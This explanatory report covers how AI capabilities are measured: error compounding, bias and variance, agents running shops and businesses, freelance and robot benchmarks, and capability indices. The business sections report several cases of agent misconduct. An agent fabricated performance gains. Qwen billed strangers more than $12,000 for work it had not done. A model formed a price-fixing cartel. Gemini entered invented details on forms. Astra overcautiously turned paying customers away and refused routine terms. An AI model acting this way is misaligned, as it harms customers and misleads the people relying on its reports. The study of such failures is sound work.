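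Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, about ten times as many. A test of single steps would show only a gain of less than one percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for diminishing returns.

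This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, which a long execution test can check by recording accuracy at every step. Zhao points out that researchers can also insert mistakes into such a task. If a model does worse when its earlier work contains an error, its risk of error rises after its first mistake, much as an imitator's does in Ross and Bagnell's analysis. The mistake has little effect if the model detects and corrects it.

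Novel tasks rarely come with a complete plan, so success on a test that supplies one isn't enough to show that a model can handle them. But a model that can't carry out a simple plan for 1,000 steps probably couldn't carry out a harder one that it had to devise itself.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate errors that a model repeats from errors that vary between attempts. They use a standard formula from statistics:

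error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, a model with high bias keeps choosing the same wrong answer, while one with high variance switches between answers. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They compare failures from bias to consistently pursuing a wrong objective, and failures from variance to industrial accidents.

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a task with success probability p contributes (1 − p)² to the squared bias and p(1 − p) to the variance. The booking assistant that fails at random has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so 90% of its error is variance. The one that always fails on bicycles has an average squared bias of 0.1 and no variance.

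Counting only successes and failures becomes misleading on long tasks. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each of 500 steps. It would complete the task only 0.7% of the time, so six attempts would all fail 96% of the time. The agent would seem unable to do the task, even though its failures were random. Random mistakes may explain why METR's agents never completed some long tasks. To find out, researchers have to check whether the same thing went wrong in every attempt.

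The paper's name comes from a theory that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. In an artificial environment, Hägele and colleagues found that variance became the main source of error as models grew. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its behaviour has become less erratic. If training cuts a model's squared bias from 0.10 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.05 to 0.03, variance's share of the error rises from 33% to 75%, although both bias and variance have fallen. The model would be more reliable overall, but a larger share of its remaining failures would be unpredictable.

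Repetition can reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If the randomly failing assistant worked out each booking three times and used the majority answer, its accuracy would rise from 90% to 97.2%, while the other assistant's would stay at 90%. The method also requires comparing the results before acting on them, which an agent can no longer do once it has bought a non-refundable ticket.

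## Models at work in shops, jobs and factories

A test's designers decide in advance what can happen in it. When a company puts a model to work, customers haggle, suppliers run out of stock and mistakes cost real money. Some of these events will be new to the model in ways no test designer would have anticipated. Models can also show competence outside the planned test. In 2026, agents under test acted competently on outside systems that nobody had intended them to reach.

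Results from deployment are weak evidence of why a model succeeds or fails. If a shop run by a model loses money, a person running it might have lost money too, and researchers seldom have a second shop for comparison. They also seldom record how familiar each situation was to the model. The shop's balance combines the results of routine tasks, such as reordering soft drinks, with those of unusual ones, such as selling a tungsten cube to an office worker.

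### A shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. Andon's staff filled the fridge and, without telling the model, acted as the wholesaler. The model had to keep notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

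Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that a model running a shop quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service and refused to sell harmful items. The model still lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When staff began asking for metal cubes, it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss. It also let customers talk it into discounts and free goods.

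In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5) and gave them better tools. The shop's software now showed what each item had cost, and the model could collect payment before ordering. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Making the model check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer was among the most effective changes.

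Adding a second model as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suggests that the chief executive shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

The improvement was real, but nobody can say how much of it came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions changed over the same months and the staff grew tired of pressing for bargains. Running the old model with the new tools in another office would have helped separate these causes. The customers clearly mattered too. When Wall Street Journal journalists tested the system in their newsroom, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish,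 according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

Simulations allow fairer comparisons, since every model can run the same business several times. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs of Andon's Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. In a version with rival machines, it organised a price-fixing cartel, unlike the generous office shopkeeper. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, which is not a measured result from human players.

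### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to think of a business, build its website and find customers, whereas the office shop came with premises and customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the main rules: no unsolicited messages to potential customers, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and no product that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot. Human help was not allowed.

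All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra ranked first because it spent the least. A model that did nothing would have beaten it, and Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, Andon thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away.

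Claude could find customers, but it paid too much for them. Its funeral-programme business took in the most money of the 15 businesses, $338 from two sales, but also made the largest loss. It must have spent about $841. Neon did more without help than the other two, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have.

These losses are weaker evidence about the models' abilities than the headlines suggested, because 77 hours is very little time to make a new business profitable. Faisal reports that Claude turned 1.7% of clicks on its adverts into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Claude's revenue and losses imply that its five businesses spent about $1,711 in total. At a rate of 4%, with the same average price and no extra costs, they would have brought in about $1,642 and still made a small loss.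 A competent person might well have lost money too, and Andon's trial included no human competitors, so it did not measure how far the models fell short of people.

The reported losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon did not publish. An earlier trial suggests that this cost could exceed all other spending. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received a computer, $300 and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $360 on real-world transactions and about $2,800 on computing, or $400 per agent. If computing for each of the 15 businesses also cost about $400, that alone would have exceeded the average loss for each of the three models.

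### Missing knowledge, poor steering and inconsistency

Some failures in these trials came from facts the model lacked. In the first phase of Project Vend, the shopkeeper told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. In the second, an employee wanted to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper and its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would know about that law either, but the models could search the web, so part of the problem was that they did not think to check.

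Other agents lost knowledge they once had. In April 2026, Andon put a Gemini agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human baristas and a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. According to Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, it then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon thinks earlier orders had dropped out of the text available to the model. The same weakness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and better memory software might fix much of it.

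An agent's memory can also preserve mistakes. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a company, HurumoAI, and staffed it almost entirely with AI agents. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how the agent in charge of technology reported a 40% improvement in the app's mobile performance when no development had taken place. Agents stored such inventions in memory and later recalled them as fact. Each invention therefore widened the gap between an agent's stored record and its actual situation, a version of the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

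In other cases, the model had the facts it needed and chose badly. The Project Vend shopkeeper kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the neighboring staff fridge. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a similar failure by GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The model made several good changes to the code, but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. The agents given unpublished research questions also fell short despite competent engineering.

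Some of this poor steering may come from models applying their skills to a different goal. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the shopkeeper act like a friend who wants to be nice, though its instructions were to make a profit. Bottleneck Labs saw a model respond to an unexpected obstacle with fraud. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 found that email providers were blocking its messages, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The company voided all the invoices.

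Inconsistency is harder to establish, because these trials did not put the same agent in the same situation twice. The clearest example is the shopkeeper's discount for Anthropic employees. When a customer pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, the model agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the deadline on others. Forgetting could explain both cases. It explains less well an episode at the end of March 2025, when the shopkeeper claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver goods by hand. The model had recovered by the next day, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

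Many failures fit more than one of these descriptions, but the second phase of Project Vend suggests which are easiest to repair. The new tools mostly supplied information, such as costs and delivery times, and ordinary trading improved a great deal. The model was still willing to believe and please customers. It accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, and then announced that another employee had been elected to the job.

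Most of the individual tasks in these businesses were also familiar. Training data includes a great deal about building websites, ordering bread and buying adverts, and the models did these tasks fairly well. Andon Labs had already found in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents handled smaller tasks well but were not ready to manage a business alone. The new elements in each business were the combination of tasks, the particular customers and the need to decide what to do next. The trials do not show which of these caused the most trouble.

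### Paid projects

Freelance work offers a clearer standard of success than a new business, because a client has already paid a person for an acceptable result. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 such projects, including animations, architectural designs, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent received the client's brief and files, and succeeded only if human evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

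In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many submissions were incomplete or poorly made, and some contained files that did not open. The agents did better at making sound effects, editing audio and writing reports. The agents all date from 2025, so their scores are a baseline for measuring progress, not an estimate of what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do.

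OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) reports very different results for models from the same year. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied the necessary files and context. Other professionals then compared each model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better.

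The two criteria are similar, so most of the difference must come from the work itself. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, compared with about 29 for a Remote Labor Index project, and success rates fall as tasks get longer. GDPval tasks also mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects require an agent to judge how a film or 3D model looks. Novelty probably explains less of the difference, because product animations and floor plans are common jobs even when the particular one is new.

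Results also depend on how complete the instructions are. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 less context, in prompts less than half as long, its results got worse because it had trouble working out what was missing. An employee would ask for the missing information, but neither benchmark measures this ability well, because GDPval allows the model only one attempt and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. The office shopkeeper had to deal with vague and misleading requests all day, so a high GDPval score would not have predicted its profits well.

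### Robots in homes and factories

Robotics has produced one of the few trials with both a known degree of novelty and something like a control group. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model to control two-armed wheeled robots and had them tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, moved clothes to a laundry basket and straightened the bedding.

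The researchers trained versions of the model on data from between three and 104 places and tested them in the same unfamiliar rooms. Performance generally improved with the number of places. With 104, the model did these chores about as well as a version that had trained in the test rooms.

The variety of the training data also mattered. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training came from mobile robots doing household chores. The rest included data from other types of robot, and images and text from the web. When the researchers left out the data from other robots, performance fell substantially, even though the number of homes stayed the same.

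The robots did familiar chores in new homes. In the booking assistant example, this is closer to handling an unseen station than to handling a hospital's operating theatres. Even so, the robots could fail on details of a new home, such as an unfamiliar drawer handle or a cabinet that was hard to open. They also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, so a robot that completed a chore once might not complete it every time.

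Google DeepMind tried its robots in a more demanding but probably more familiar workplace. In November 2026 it announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The model controlled humanoid robots from Apptronik on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them on trays in the order each car required. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate, Google DeepMind's own figure from what it calls a pilot.

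The developers had many opportunities to train the robots for factory work. Apptronik's chief executive said that the models improved greatly over a few weeks of further training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can generate thousands of simulated attempts from a filmed scene, which the developers combine with real demonstrations, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). By March 2025, Apptronik's robots had already collected data in a Mercedes-Benz production environment, and employees had taught them by remote control, according to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network*.

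Google has not disclosed how much of this material came from the same lines or involved the same brackets. If much of it did, the trial mainly shows that the model can repeat a practised task when the parts lie in different positions. That ability is valuable to a car maker, but the trial would be weak evidence of how the robot would handle a new component. Google could test this by adding an unfamiliar bracket to the bins, without further training, and comparing the robot's success rate on it with its rate on the usual parts.

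The value of a 96% success rate also depends on what counts as one success. If a success is a whole tray, a person would have to correct one tray in 25. If it is a single bracket, and errors are independent, only 44% of 20-bracket trays would be entirely right. The robots could do better by detecting their own mistakes, and Google says they did fill gaps in the trays without help.

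## Whether a score on one test predicts scores on others

Many customers have to choose a model from its published scores on other people's tests, without trying it on their own work. If broad training gives a model a general ability, those scores should be informative, because models that do well on some tests should also do well on tests they were not built for. One number per model should then predict much of its score on each test.

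### Fitting one number to many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to find such a number. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and the slope α determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

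Epoch estimates C for every model, and D and α for every test, from the scores alone. It estimates them all together by looking for values that make the observed scores probable. Two models that were never run on the same test can still be compared if other models were run on both models' tests. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

For example, the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI would have a capability of 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, or about 150, so it should score 59% on WeirdML. If it actually scores 45%, its capability calculated from WeirdML alone would be about 143. The fitted capability would fall between the two values, so the predictions for both scores would be somewhat wrong. Large errors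 of this kind on many tests would be evidence against a single general ability.

The errors are fairly small. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of the index to 179 models and 38 tests. On tests with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation between models on average. This overstates how well the formula predicts, because it was fitted to the same scores. The researchers also used the index to predict METR's time horizons, which were not among the tests. They estimated the relationship from about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for predictions from a single test was 62%.

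### The common factor and "Claudiness"

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for common factors in models' test scores. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then the best weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so it was close to a plain average of the tests.

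Of the other components, only the second was larger than expected from random data, and only slightly. It gave positive weights to tests in which an agent operates a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-ranked models on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 ranked lowest, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". The analysis is rough because many models lacked scores on some tests. Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the common factor look stronger than it is.

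The pattern was still visible in May 2026. Epoch also calculates an index for a single domain by keeping each test's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimating capability from only the tests in that domain. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models' software index was above their general index and their mathematics index was below it, though for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap in mathematics was within one point. Larger gaps can change scores considerably. On a test with a difficulty of 157.5 and the same slope as ARC-AGI, raising a model's capability from 155 to 160 would raise its score from 37% to 63%.

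### Why scores can rise together without a general ability

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

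Suppose a developer releases a model every year for four years and buys more translation data and more chess data to train each one. The models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on translation and 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on chess. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains both. But the translation scores might have been exactly the same if the developer had stopped buying chess data.

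Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across a group of tests, which means that two tests usually put models in a similar order. But Epoch warns that training compute and release date strongly influence such figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. A fairer comparison would use models released at about the same time with similar amounts of training compute.

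More compute can raise many scores at once even when the training recipe stays the same. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. On average, ten times as much compute raised a model's capability by roughly a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though the estimate varied a lot between families. The result could mean that larger models develop a general ability, or simply that they learn more from each part of a very broad training set.

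Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if skills carried over easily. But they might spend the money even then, because practice on a valuable task is still useful.

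An unusual test that no developer had prepared for would be more informative, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model. ARC-AGI-3, on which otherwise strong models long scored near zero, seems a good candidate, but the formula can fit any test that every model fails by assigning it a high difficulty. Only the models' ranking on a test could provide evidence against a common factor, for example if models with a high index did worse than models with a low one.

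### Whether success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another

Researchers can control for some of these influences by following a single model as it trains. They first have to allow for the possibility that two out-of-distribution tests agree only because scores on both rise with in-distribution performance. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that image-recognition models with higher accuracy on the training distribution nearly always had higher accuracy outside it too. The relationship was weaker for some changes in the data, such as those in a set of tissue images.

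*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much agreement is left once this effect is removed. The models had to judge how two sentences are related, for example that "a woman is playing the violin on stage" implies "someone is making music". The researchers fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion weights on at most 128 examples from one collection of such sentence pairs. At several points during training, they tested each model on that collection and on seven others.

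For each of the seven unfamiliar tests, the researchers fitted a curve that predicted a model's accuracy on that test from its in-distribution accuracy. They recorded how far the model scored above or below the curve. Suppose the curves predict that a model with 85% in-distribution accuracy will get 70% on one test and 60% on another, but it gets 74% and 63%. It is 4 points above the prediction on the first and 3 on the second. If a model tends to score above the prediction on both tests at the same points in training, the tests have a positive partial correlation.

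Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. The same two tests could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations did not grow stronger with model size. The largest OPT model was 86.0% accurate on one unfamiliar collection but 49.7% accurate on another, PAWS, where guessing gets 50%. The largest OLMo2 model got 69.6% on PAWS but 60.7% on a collection of science sentences, where the OPT model got 76.8%.

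These results are a good reason not to treat success on one out-of-distribution test as evidence of general robustness. They are weaker evidence against a common factor behind scores on different tests. When a model is close to guessing, changes in its score are mostly noise, which should not correlate across tests. The experiment also compared models at different points in training, whereas a buyer needs to compare finished models. It covered one type of task and fairly old models, and the researchers could not determine whether those models had seen the tests in pretraining.

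### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

A single index treats every question in a test alike, though the questions may require very different things. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates individual questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how uncommon a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate figure gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

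GPT-4o applied these scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions that demand less on every other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. If there were four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its high third ability doesn't make up for that. To make their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models to turn a question's ratings into a probability of success.

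Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account from the company where some of the researchers work, reports that these predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Judging that figure requires knowing how often a model succeeds. Llama correctly answered 62% of the questions that mainly required natural science, so always predicting success would have been right for 62% of them.

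Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with stronger alternatives, including predictors based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a question's text) and a language model fine-tuned to make the prediction. On new questions from familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative did, and their probabilities were more accurate. On tasks and tests that the program had not trained on, they were substantially better. Unlike a rating such as "needs advanced logic", a pattern in a question's wording may not mean the same thing in every test.

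However, tasks that were new to the program making the predictions were not necessarily new to the model whose success it predicted. All the questions came from existing benchmarks, which may have been in the models' training data. The scale for how uncommon a question is is meant to allow for this, but GPT-4o could only estimate how likely a question was to have appeared elsewhere. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) still uses the ratings, to predict failures before a model answers.

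### Forecasts from small training runs

Developers want to predict how well a large model will do before they train it, while they can still change the plan. They train small models, measure the loss (the error in predicting text), and extrapolate it to larger ones. They then need to convert the loss into a test score. The usual method measures loss on text from the same source as the training data, which makes it hard to compare models trained on different mixtures of data.

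Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, measure the loss on specially written text instead. A language model extracts the main concepts from the questions in 16 tests, such as those on mathematics or programming. The researchers find web pages about these concepts, and a language model rewrites them as new explanations and problems. For each of six domains, they fit this curve:

score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(α(L − β)))

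L is the loss, γ is the score from guessing, and α and β set the steepness and midpoint of the curve. Across models with different designs, sizes and training data, the average squared error was 0.00151, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. An earlier method by Ge and colleagues (2025), which gives some tokens more weight in the ordinary loss, did not track scores well when the training data varied. When Sun and colleagues changed the data mixture halfway through a training run, the ordinary loss jumped, but the new loss kept nearly the same relationship to test scores.

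In a series of small models with 10 to 324 million weights active at a time, the new loss also fell steadily as computing increased. This is encouraging for forecasts, but the error of 4 points measures how closely a curve fits models whose scores are already known. A forecast for a larger model would also include the error in its predicted loss. With hypothetical values of 25% for γ, 10 for α and 1.5 for β, a loss of 1.50 gives a score of 62.5% and a loss of 1.45 gives 71.7%, so an error of about 3% in the loss would change the forecast by 9 points. The method also needs existing tests to write its text from, so a good forecast for mathematics would not show how the model will do at a task nobody has tested.

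### What a buyer or regulator can infer

If one model has a much higher index than another, a buyer can reasonably expect it to do better on an untested task of the same general kind, such as office work on a computer. Small differences are much less informative. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ten best models in late 2025 were all within about four months' progress of one another. A particular strength in software or vision could easily reverse their order.

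The buyer can't predict the score from the index alone, because the difficulty of the new task is unknown. GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI gives an index of about 142, scored 78% on one set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, another mathematics test.

A buyer can estimate a task's difficulty with a small trial. Suppose a railway wants a model to decide refund claims, and tries two older models on 50 past claims. The model with an index of 140 gets 30% right, and the one with an index of 150 gets 60%. The formula then gives a difficulty of about 147 and a slope of 0.125, so a model with an index of 158 should get about 80%. With so few claims, each score could easily be off by 7 percentage points, so the forecast is rough. But if the new model gets only 50%, the claims probably require something the index does not measure. The railway would also need to run the model on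 the same claims more than once to find out whether it fails on the same ones each time.

Regulators usually need to know whether a model could do something dangerous, and a low general index is poor evidence that it couldn't. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index included almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would have to look at those tests or commission new ones. A high index can also mislead, since developers can train for the tests it includes.
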